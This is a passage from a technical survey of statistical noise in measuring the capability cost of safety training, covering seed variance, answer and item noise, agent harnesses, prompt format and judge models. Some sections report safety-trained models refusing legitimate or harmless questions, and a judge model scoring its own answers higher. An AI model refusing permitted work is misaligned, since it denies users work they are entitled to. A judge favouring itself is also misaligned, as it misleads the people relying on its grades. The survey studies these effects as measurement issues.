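The SD across training runs is 4.4 points. The paper puts training variation at roughly twice the sampling error, apparently by comparing the 7.7-point range with a 95 percent margin. Comparing the SD with a standard error gives a ratio of about 2.5. Before running this check, the team had written down five conclusions about data and training methods. All five rested on differences smaller than 7.7 points, and the team withdrew them.

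Much of the low score seems to come from how the model answers rather than from lost knowledge. Seed 43 trailed the other two seeds by 7.6 points on the average of mathematics, commonsense and logic. If the three count equally, as they appear to, logic alone explains about 6.5 of those points. In the logic problems, the model must label a statement true, false or unknown. In one model, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements labelled correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because the model now tended to answer "unknown". The model from seed 43 also left out the requested answer line on 41 percent of problems, so the scorer had to search the rest of the text for an answer.

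Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, found much less variation. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 83 problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition, using the model's own majority answers as guidance. Three runs scored 76.4, 75.7 and 75.8 on those problems. The paper gives an SD of 0.3 points, which becomes 0.4 with the usual correction for a small sample. The SD was 0.2 when one finished model was tested three times with different decoding seeds, which fix its random word choices. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, the SD was 1.7 points across four training runs and 1.2 across decoding seeds. Subtracting the variance from decoding leaves an SD of about 1.2 points for the training itself.

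Three differences between the studies could explain the gap:

- **The amount of training.** The competition model received about 13 weight updates and the Greek model about 1,850, with a learning rate (which scales the size of each update) 20 times as high. Fewer and smaller updates give two runs less opportunity to drift apart.
- **What the model learned.** The competition model learned from solutions it had written itself, while the Greek model had to learn to reason in another language.
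- **The scoring.** Gkountouras and colleagues averaged 32 answers per problem. The Greek test used one answer, always taking the most likely next word, so a small change in the weights could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

All three differ at once, so the two studies cannot show which matters most. The gap is probably real for the AMC problems. With three runs each, the true SD could be 2.3 to 27.7 points for the Greek model and about 0.2 to 2.4 for the competition model, so the ranges barely overlap. For AIME, the competition model's range extends to about 6 points, so the two studies could easily have the same true SD.

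Other studies mostly fall in between. Pant and colleagues say that seed variation in their Nepali models was the same size as test-set variation. Their seed standard deviations were 0.62 to 0.97 points on chrF++, and the 95 percent interval for a single model was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which implies a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5. The variation from seeds was therefore 1.2 to 2.2 times the variation from the choice of test items. They conclude that a difference of about one point between single runs is not interpretable.

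*PRISM* (2026) trains a model to design teams of cooperating AI agents and compares several training methods, with three runs each from the same checkpoint. Most SDs on individual benchmarks were below 0.6 points, and the largest was 1.94, on a set of algebra problems. The average over all benchmarks varied by 0.20 points or less, because ups and downs on different tests partly cancelled. This made it possible to detect a small loss from plain supervised fine-tuning, which lowered the average from 83.03 to 82.31 despite large gains on two of the tests. Averaging helps less when one bad seed harms several skills together, as seed 43 did in the Greek study.

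The number of runs an experiment needs depends heavily on the seed SD. The Greek team calculated that, with an SD of 4.4 points, it would need about 11 runs of each recipe to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 runs of each for a difference of 3.2 points. The team could not afford either number of runs.

### Safety training with several seeds

A few studies from 2026 repeat actual safety training and also test capability. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by having a second model attack it with disguised harmful requests. They compared their method, DACE, with an earlier one, MAGIC, using three seeds for each. One of the three MAGIC runs was the published one.

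| Capability test | SD across MAGIC runs | SD across DACE runs | DACE average minus MAGIC average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions, whole prompts) | 1.8 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.3 | 1.0 | +1.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (wins against another model's responses) | 1.1 | 0.7 | +2.8 |

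Safety scores varied about as much between seeds, with SDs of up to 1.6 points, but the differences in safety between methods were much larger. On one set of adversarial prompts, the models trained with MAGIC gave unsafe responses 19.7 percent of the time and those trained with DACE 6.9 percent. One run of each method would have been enough to detect this difference. Capability differences tend to be smaller, so the same seed variation makes them harder to detect.

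Yu and colleagues count a difference as real when it clearly exceeds the standard deviation between runs. By this standard, the only capability difference they rely on is the one on AlpacaEval 2. Allowing for only three runs per method, the 95 percent interval for that difference is about 0.7 to 4.9 points, so their conclusion seems sound. The interval for IFEval is about −2 to +4 points, too wide to show that the methods are equal.

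They also conclude from the similar scores on a second IFEval measure that safety training does not weaken instruction following. The seed comparison doesn't support this, because both methods are safety training. If each had lowered the score by 3 points, their scores would still be similar. Measuring the effect of safety training would require including the starting model in the comparison.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does include the starting model. It compares two ways of giving a language model a new set of beliefs, using three seeds for each, though neither is safety training. On 198 GPQA questions, the original model scored 62.6 percent. The models from the first method scored 57.1, 55.0 and 58.6 percent, and those from the second scored 55.8, 52.3 and 50.2 percent. All six lost capability, but they are not six independent confirmations because they share one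 baseline score and one set of questions. The size of the loss is much less certain, since a single run of the first method could have shown a loss of 4.0 points or 7.6.

The same experiment shows how misleading an interval from one run can be. On a measure of the models' behaviour, the difference between the two methods was +4.8 points with one seed, +4.9 with another and −11.6 with the third. The interval for the third seed, which accounted for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, ran from −18.2 to −4.9. A team that had used only that seed would have reported a significant effect in the opposite direction from the other two.

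Some papers repeat the training but don't show the variation. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) trained every safety method with three seeds and reports the averages in its main results. An average of three runs is more reliable than one run, but readers need the individual scores or a standard deviation to judge how much more.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) does not report seed variation in its main table. A 7-billion-parameter model's average over four tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding fell from 67.7 to 62.1 after ordinary fine-tuning on safety data, and to 65.8 with the paper's own RL method. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the RL method raised the average by 1.7 points, almost entirely because MMLU rose from 67.65 to 74.40. Seed variation is unlikely to explain that rise, because MMLU varied so little in the DACE experiment. But the table also lists exactly 74.40 for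 a different model trained with the same method, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Using checkpoints instead of new runs

A training run produces many checkpoints, and testing them takes far less compute than training again. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether the variation between the last checkpoints of one run could substitute for the variation between runs. They pretrained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten differing only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of their data. For each benchmark, they compared the SD across these models with the SD across the final checkpoints of a single run, both divided by the average score.

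Benchmarks with noisier final checkpoints also varied more between runs. The R² was 0.82 when runs differed in starting weights and 0.86 when they differed in data order, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line. Heineman and colleagues therefore use checkpoint noise to measure how noisy a benchmark is, since it requires no extra training.

This is good evidence for using checkpoints to choose between benchmarks, but weaker evidence for using them to calculate an error bar, because a high R² does not mean the two SDs are equal. If the checkpoint SD were always half the seed SD, the R² would be 1, and every interval based on checkpoints would be too narrow.

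Checkpoints from one run also share a seed, so if an unlucky seed lowers all the late checkpoints by about the same amount, the variation among them will not reveal it. That variation is more useful as a warning against relying on small differences between models. On ARC Challenge, the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model covered a range of 1.7 points, so a 1-point difference between two such models on that test is very weak evidence of a real difference.

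Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints removes some noise. Heineman and colleagues tested how often small models ranked two pretraining datasets in the same order as larger models did. For a 30-task average, agreement rose from 68.9 to 71.3 percent when they averaged checkpoint scores for both sizes. They note that averaging reduces only one of many sources of noise. It also slightly changes what is being measured, since a company releases one checkpoint and the averaged score describes several.

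The method is harder to apply to safety training, where scores can change quickly and in a consistent direction. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using one seed and saving a checkpoint after each of up to 12 epochs. The original model refused 2 percent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, while one trained version refused 74 percent after four epochs. Later checkpoints often refused fewer harmless questions but gave more unsafe responses elsewhere. An SD across those epochs would mostly measure the progress of training. A team could instead fit a smooth curve and measure the scatter around it, or save several checkpoints close to the end, but both approaches would still miss random effects shared by every checkpoint in the run.

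Another substitute for repeated training is to have one trained model answer the same prompts several times. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, took this approach because there were not enough resources to retrain each of its seven models with several seeds. It kept the trained weights fixed and generated five answers to each of 50 prompts. The results varied by a few points, but the paper acknowledges that repeated answers do not replace retraining.

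### From small models to large ones

None of these experiments retrained a model anywhere near the size of the largest commercial ones, and they do not establish whether seed variation grows with size. The SD on AMC was 0.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model in the study by Gkountouras and colleagues and 0.7 for a 9-billion-parameter one, but three runs are too few to distinguish these values. The Greek model, with 36 billion parameters, had an SD of 4.4, but that study used a different recipe, test and scoring method. The Greek model also activates only about 4 billion of its parameters for each piece of text, and its developers say it is an open question whether this design increases seed variation.

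Chang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison across sizes, having repeated their experiment at 150 and 300 million parameters for one pretraining dataset. The prompt-by-prompt correlation between models from different pretraining runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion, so the pattern was similar over a nearly sevenfold range of sizes. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters is far outside that range, and these correlations are for refusals rather than capability.

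Repeated runs of a small model can still reveal an unstable recipe. If one run in five fails, a developer has good reason to check the large model for the same problem. Stability in the small model is weaker evidence about the large one, because a recipe may become unstable at a larger size, as happened with the larger version of BERT in Jordan's experiments.

There is so little evidence for large models because repeating their training takes so much compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Post-training can take far less, as with the competition-mathematics training, which took 1.2 GPU-hours per run. Many teams that could never repeat their pretraining could therefore repeat their safety training, which is what they need to repeat when the baseline is a fixed checkpoint.

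### What one run can support

A developer with one training run can support a claim about the resulting checkpoint with an interval that accounts for variation in items and answers. For a claim about the training recipe, it is useful to calculate how large the standard deviation across seeds would have to be to make the result non-significant. This example reuses the invented 1,000-item test, where variation in items and answers gives a standard error of 1.56 points, and assumes the claim concerns only one prompt format.

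| Measured capability cost | Significant if the seed SD is below |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 1.3 points |
| 6 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 4.9 points |

The developer can then compare the threshold with seed SDs from similar training. A loss of 10 points would remain significant even with the Greek study's SD of 4.4 points. A loss of 4 points would not be significant with the SD of 1.8 points that Yu and colleagues found on IFEval, or with the SDs of 1.56 and 2.28 points that *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found on two tasks using eight seeds. By this standard, the 17.1-point loss that Xie and colleagues measured after training on STAR-1 is very unlikely to be due to the choice of seed, but the average losses of 2 to 4 points in *Alignment Pretraining* could be.

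Borrowing an SD from another study assumes that scores vary equally between runs in both studies, which is risky when the other study had only three runs. The SD also gives little information about occasional failures. One of the three Greek runs scored far below the others, which is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent.

Developers often train many variants while looking for a good recipe, so they have more evidence than a single run. After discarding its comparisons of single runs, the Greek team pooled 15 separately trained models and compared those with a second phase of training to those without. The two groups differed by 6.9 points. This is smaller than the range between the team's three seeds, but with 15 runs, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. A developer who trains some variants with safety data and some without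 could estimate capability cost in the same way, as long as the two groups are otherwise similar.

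## Experiments that test the same model again

Once a team has fixed its two checkpoints, the training seed no longer adds uncertainty, but the choice of items, the randomness in the answers, the prompt format, the scorer and the computers that run the test still do. These sources are much easier to measure than seed variation, so the experiments are larger. However, most of these experiments compare unrelated models, and a baseline and its safety-trained version probably behave more alike than unrelated models do.

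### Items and answers

Wang collected millions of scored answers from many models on many tests and compared every model with every other, for more than 100,000 pairs. For each pair, Wang took the score difference on every item and calculated its standard error. Where models had answered the same item several times, Wang also separated answer noise from item noise, the part that comes from the choice of items. The separation is most precise on the mathematics test MATH500, where each model answered each of the 500 problems about 1,000 times.

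For most pairs, the total noise, measured by the paired standard error of the difference, was close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error of one model's score. Readers can use this formula to check a published comparison that has no error bars. On a test of 500 items where the models score about 70 percent, the standard error is about 2 points, so a reported loss of 3 points from one answer per item is not significant. The formula probably overestimates the noise a little for a capability cost. In the 200-question example, it gives 3.06 points, while the paired standard error was 2.64.

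Answer noise was usually larger than item noise in these paired comparisons, at least at the commonly used temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, the standard error from items was typically less than half of the standard error from answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes bugs in real software, it was about a sixth for two models trained from the same checkpoint. That pair is the closest in Wang's data to a baseline and its safety-trained version. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer per task.

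The potential gain is clearest on HumanEval, which has only 164 coding problems. These are Wang's figures for models that solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

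A team needs both pairing and averaging to detect a loss of 4 points, because pairing doesn't remove the noise in each model's answers and averaging doesn't remove the variation in question difficulty that the two models share. Even with both, by Miller's sample-size rule, the true loss must be about 1.4 times the smallest significant difference for the team to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

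On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 left the total noise about the same, but the larger part changed from answer noise to item noise. This agrees with Miller's calculation that a low temperature mostly turns noise that repeated answers could remove into noise they cannot.

Teams can also make mistakes when they estimate the two parts. A common method is to run the whole test five times and take the SD of the five scores. Wang shows that, for 100 items, the typical error of the resulting variance estimate is about 22 times that of an estimate calculated from the item-level results of the same five runs. Item noise is even harder to estimate, because an average of five answers still contains some answer noise, which looks like a difference between items. On MATH500, ignoring this leftover noise made the estimated item variance wrong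 by about 70 percent, even with 2,000 resampled items. Subtracting it fixes the problem.

All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the pattern may not hold for ratings of helpfulness or writing. The analysis also treats items as independent. The rule of thumb understates the noise on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance, because models that are guessing do not tend to miss the same items.

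Averaging also raises a question about what counts as capability. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time on every item and another is right 90 percent. Wang points out that taking the most common of many answers would make both nearly perfect. If safety training made a model's answers less consistent, someone who asks once would see a loss, but someone who asks many times and uses the most common answer might not.

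### Refusals that depend on chance

A safety-trained model sometimes refuses a legitimate test question, and most scorers count the refusal as a wrong answer. If the model refuses on some attempts and answers on others, the refusals add noise to its answers that the baseline may not have.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change in this way. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five decoding seeds at each. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Over the 20 attempts, between 18 and 28 percent of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. With the temperature fixed, the five seeds disagreed on this share of prompts:

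| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

These percentages overstate how much an average score varies between runs. A prompt counts as changed if even one answer differs from the rest, and some changes are only between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduces the average share of changed prompts over 20 attempts from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Changes on different prompts also tend to cancel out in the average. For Llama at a temperature of 1.0, a single answer differed from the majority of five on 9.7 percent of prompts. If those differences are independent, the refusal rate over all 876 prompts would vary by only about 1 percentage point between runs.

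Changes in individual answers matter more to a team that wants to know which questions the safety-trained model now refuses. Larsen found that one answer per prompt from Llama identified the majority label 98.7 percent of the time at a temperature of 0, but only 90.3 percent of the time at 1.0. Using three answers per prompt raised the figure at 1.0 to 94.8 percent.

The unstable prompts were mostly borderline ones. Larsen's stricter measure counts a prompt as unstable if more than a fifth of its 20 answers differ from the majority label. By that measure, 89 percent of the 112 requests related to copyright were unstable, and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Ordinary mathematics questions are far from borderline, so refusals probably add little noise to a mathematics score. They could add much more on a biology or computer-security test, where a legitimate question can resemble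 a dangerous one.

### Hardware and batching

At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, so it should write the same answer every time. In Larsen's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote five identical answers to 73.4 percent of the prompts at this temperature, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent.

The likely cause is the same kind of rounding difference that makes training runs hard to repeat exactly. Graphics processors handle several prompts together in a *batch*, and the makeup of the batch can change the order of the calculations and so how the results are rounded. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies batch size as the factor that makes a model's output vary on a single processor.

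Results vary more between computing set-ups when the number format has fewer significant digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and the more precise FP16, on mathematics and coding tests. The probability of the most likely next word had a standard deviation between set-ups of 0.22 to 0.54 percentage points in BF16 and 0.03 to 0.08 in FP16, typically about a sevenfold difference.

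A change of half a percentage point in a word's probability matters only when two words are almost equally likely. But a long answer contains many near-ties, and one different word can lead the model into a different line of reasoning. The final answer often stays the same, though, so the share of answers whose text varies is a poor guide to how much the score varies.

In a capability cost estimate, this variation behaves much like ordinary answer noise, and more items or more answers reduce it. A team can avoid a systematic difference by running both models with the same software, number format and batch size. Answer noise may remain even at temperature 0, so it is not safe to report that there is none.

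### Coding agents

The noise is easier to see in *agents*, which are models that use tools such as a file editor or a command line to work through a task in many steps. A small difference in an early step changes everything the model reads afterwards. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified with two *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions and decide when it has to stop. They tested each model with each harness at two temperatures and ran the whole test ten times per setting, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

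The SD between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text. A temperature of 0 did not reduce the variation, and in one harness it raised the SD for Qwen3-32B from 0.7 to 1.2 points. It also lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, which solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at 0.

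Most of this variation seems to be ordinary answer noise. The model behind Wang's rule of thumb, which describes how success rates vary between items, predicts an SD of 1.5 points for one run on 500 tasks at a 34.4 percent success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues observed the same SD for DeepSWE-preview in their other harness. If a baseline and a safety-trained model each had this SD and one run, answer noise alone would give their difference a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 4.2 points. Averaging four runs of each model would halve that interval. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) averages four runs on each benchmark for two new coding models, and fixes the processors and memory available for each task.

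Such limits on computing resources can shift scores by themselves. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a 6-point gap between the set-ups with the most and least resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. This effect is systematic, unlike answer noise, so repeating the test in the same set-up would not reveal it.

The effect cancels out of a capability cost only if the limits affect both models equally, and models can use very different amounts of computation. The developers of Terminal-Bench report that Claude Sonnet 5 generated 21.6 billion tokens (pieces of text) in its leaderboard run on version 4.0, while Claude Opus 5 generated 6.5 billion. They also report that Sonnet sometimes hit the limits on time or output length. Safety training that makes a model check its work at greater length could therefore lower its score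 by causing timeouts on tasks it could solve with more time.

Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the length limit. The developers removed two tasks because of refusals. Removing them is reasonable for comparing coding skill, but a team measuring capability cost should keep such tasks, since refusing legitimate work is one of the losses it is trying to measure.

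Evidence on how much the harness affects scores is mixed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was significant. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Shandong University, with five models and nearly 500 tasks. The most elaborate and the simplest harness had equivalent success rates within a margin of 5 points, but a third harness did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13 percent of results, the same as rerunning an unchanged set-up.

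*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites much larger effects. In independent tests on SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These are maximum differences, so they don't contradict the finding that two competent harnesses often perform alike. The paper also gives an example of an interaction between model and harness, in which adding a search assistant to an otherwise identical set-up reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. Using the same harness for both models would not have prevented this, because their order depended on which harness was used.

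### Prompt format

Researchers have known for several years that small changes to a prompt can change scores. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points on some tests, and paraphrasing the instructions could change the ranking of models. It also cites a dissenting paper by Hua and colleagues, which attributes much of this sensitivity to rigid scoring. A scorer that accepts only "B" will mark "The answer is B" as wrong, so a new prompt may lower the score by making the longer form more common.

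In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made a broader measurement on eight existing tests. They added typos and extra spaces, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted irrelevant context such as a persona, and paraphrased the questions. Of the altered prompts that people and a judge model checked, 99.8 percent kept all the information needed to answer. The next table gives the drop in accuracy under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

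| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so they overstate the difference between two sensible prompts. Paraphrasing, which is closest to two teams writing their own instructions, hardly changed most models' scores. Reasoning before answering helped only slightly. Three word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

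Romanou and colleagues also attribute roughly half of the variance in the open models' results to prompt changes, and more than a quarter for the commercial models. This is the variance of individual results, so it does not mean that the prompt causes half of the error in an average score. If a new format makes a model lose 5 percent of the items and gain a different 5 percent, all of those items add to the prompt variance, but the average score stays the same. Each model also answered each version of an item only once, so some of the variance attributed to prompts is random variation in the model's answers, and the reported share is an upper bound.

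For a capability cost, only the method-by-format interaction (*F* in the variance formula) matters. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models give a rough idea of how large it can be, since they differ mainly in their post-training. The worst padding lowered Llama 3.1's score by about 10.5 points and Llama 3.3's by about 6.7. If the same padding was worst for both, it would change the difference between their scores by almost 4 points from the clean prompt. Typos and spacing would change it by only 0.4 points. Llama 3.3's new post-training covered much more than safety, so this shows only that post-training can change a model's sensitivity to format.

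Direct measurements on safety-trained models are scarce, and the closest one concerns safety scores rather than capability scores. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) tested models aligned with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Ouyang and colleagues used on GPT-3. Slight changes to a harmful prompt significantly changed how often these models complied. For some combinations of model and prompt change, more than 60 percent of responses went from safe to unsafe. Models trained with reinforcement learning shifted less. Sensitivity to the prompt may therefore depend on the training method. This is a reason to expect some interaction between prompt and training method on capability tests too, though its size could be quite different.

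*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) studies how well models complete decisions that follow a dialogue. It tests the pretrained and aligned versions of each model in two formats, plain text and a chat format with markers that separate the speakers. It also tries 14 other wordings. A team could run the same four combinations of version and format on a capability test, calculate the score change between versions in each format, and subtract one change from the other. Any difference beyond answer and item noise would be the interaction between alignment and format.

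This design is especially useful when the baseline is a pretrained model, which has not been trained on the chat format. Testing both models in chat format puts the baseline at a disadvantage and can hide a real capability cost. Testing both in plain text may put the safety-trained model at a disadvantage and exaggerate the cost. Testing each model in its usual format is closest to how people would use them, but the result then combines the effects of training and format.

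### Judges and other scorers

Developers often use a judge model to grade tests without a single right answer, such as writing or advice, and judges vary in generosity. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test, and then graded all the answers on a ten-point scale. Differences in the judges' generosity accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in a model's overall score when one judge graded one answer to each question.

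Generosity by itself cancels in a capability cost if one judge grades both models. The problem is a judge that is harsher on one model than on the other. Here are the average scores that the five judges gave to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2:

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
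| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |

Four judges scored Gemini higher, but GPT-5.2 scored its own answers higher, and by a larger margin. The 95 percent intervals for the two scores it gave are only ±0.12 points, so a team that used GPT-5.2 as its only judge would have reported a significant difference favoring GPT-5.2, the reverse of the other four judges' result.

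More questions would not have corrected this, because a judge that takes half a point off for a cautious tone does so on every question. As in Messing's formula, only more judges reduce this part of the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated the size of this error from 350,000 judgments. With one judge and 30 questions, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale of 0 to 5, depending on the question set. With unlimited questions, it would still be 0.40 to 1.09. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the panel of nine judges included a deliberately weak one. The systems compared were also quite varied. A baseline and its safety-trained version probably write more alike, though a judge could still react to the refusals and warnings that safety training adds.

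Using several judges averages out their individual biases. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges across the questions, which costs no more than using one judge throughout. With five judgments per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51 percent of simulated trials, and rotation reduced this to 20 percent. For a paired comparison, the team should also have the same judge grade both models' answers to each question. Rotation does not remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge underrates answers that contain warnings, adding more judges gives a more precise estimate of a biased score, and a team would need human graders or questions with checkable answers to detect the bias.

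Another option is to show the judge both answers and ask which is better. In Anand's data this almost eliminated the judges' individual leanings, and one judge was enough. But a system's answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Presenting every pair in both orders balances this out.

Judge models also give inconsistent verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Recovering the majority verdict with 95 percent reliability took 11 repetitions. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so a judge would be more consistent when one answer is clearly better. Larsen found less noise in a simpler task. When two answers were identical, the judge gave them different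 labels 0.4 percent of the time for Llama and 3.6 percent of the time for Qwen 2.5.

This kind of noise averages out over many questions, but the wording of the judge's instructions is harder to deal with because every question shares it. In Yagubyan's experiment, switching to an equivalent wording changed the majority verdict in 25 percent of the cases tested. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items and compared how often each judge agreed with itself across two wordings and when it saw the same wording twice. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when the judge rated a summary from 1 to 5.

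Stored responses can hide a judge's noise. The service that Anand used to reach the models saved earlier responses, and at first 99.8 percent of the repeated judgments were copies of the originals, which would have made the judges appear almost perfectly consistent. A team that repeats any part of its test should check that each response is new.

Scorers that don't use a language model can be wrong too, and the experiment behind *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also had a scoring artefact. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If both models fail those tasks whatever they write, a true loss of 4 points on the sound tasks would appear as 2.8 points on the whole test. Adding more tasks of the same quality would narrow the interval around the wrong number, so the team has to repair or remove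 the broken ones.

### The sources compared

The relative size of these sources depends on the test and its settings. Answer noise exceeds item noise on CRUXEval at one temperature and falls below it at another. In Brittlebench, prompt changes account for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but items account for most of it on TruthfulQA and ARC. Judge bias may matter most on a conversation test and is absent from a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Time and memory limits mainly affect agents. The sizes below are a guide to what to check for, but they can't simply be added together because they use different measures and come from different models.

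| Source | Measured size | Does pairing cancel it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Standard error on HumanEval, with answers averaged: 4 points unpaired, 1–2 paired (Wang) | Mostly; uneven effects of training remain | More items |
| Answer noise | SD of 0.7–1.8 points per run on 500 agent tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) | No | More answers or more items |
| Changing refusals | 5–12% of harmful prompts at temperature 0, 13–24% at 1.0 (Larsen) | No | More answers or more items |
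| Hardware and batching | Five identical answers at temperature 0 for only 18–73% of prompts (Larsen) | No | More answers; the same set-up for both models |
| Time and memory limits | 6 points between extreme set-ups (Anthropic) | Only if the limits affect both models equally | Generous limits |
| Agent harness | 0–8 points among three harnesses (Golev) | Only the effect that both models share | Several harnesses |
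| Prompt format | Worst-case drops of 0–22 points (Romanou and colleagues) | Only the effect that both models share | Several formats |
| Judge | Difference between two models from −0.47 to +0.19 on a ten-point scale (Zhu and colleagues) | Generosity cancels; leanings toward one model do not | Several judges; checkable answers for shared bias |

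## Simulations of nested bootstraps

The item bootstrap in the 200-question example resampled only the questions. A *nested bootstrap* resamples the training runs as well. It needs no variance formula and works with almost any kind of score, but with few runs its intervals can be far too narrow. To see when this happens, researchers can simulate many experiments with a true difference they have chosen and measure the method's *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain that difference. For a 95 percent interval, coverage should be 95 percent.

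### Resampling runs and items together

Suppose a team trains three models with a safety recipe and three with a control recipe, and all six models answer the same 1,000 items. The bootstrap then works as follows:

1. Draw three runs at random from the safety-trained runs, putting each one back before the next draw. Do the same for the control runs.
2. Draw 1,000 items in the same way, and use this one set of items for every run from both recipes.
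3. Calculate each recipe's average score on these runs and items, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting differences. The middle 95 percent of them form the interval.

The shared set of items in step 2 keeps the comparison paired. If each run had its own set, the bootstrap would treat 1,000 items answered by three runs as 3,000 separate items.

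Pooling all the scored answers and resampling them individually is even worse. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analysed this method for film ratings, where customers and films combine in the same way as runs and items. The method understates the variance from a source by a factor at least as large as the number of answers that share that source. Each run here supplies 1,000 answers, so the interval would omit almost all of the seed variance.

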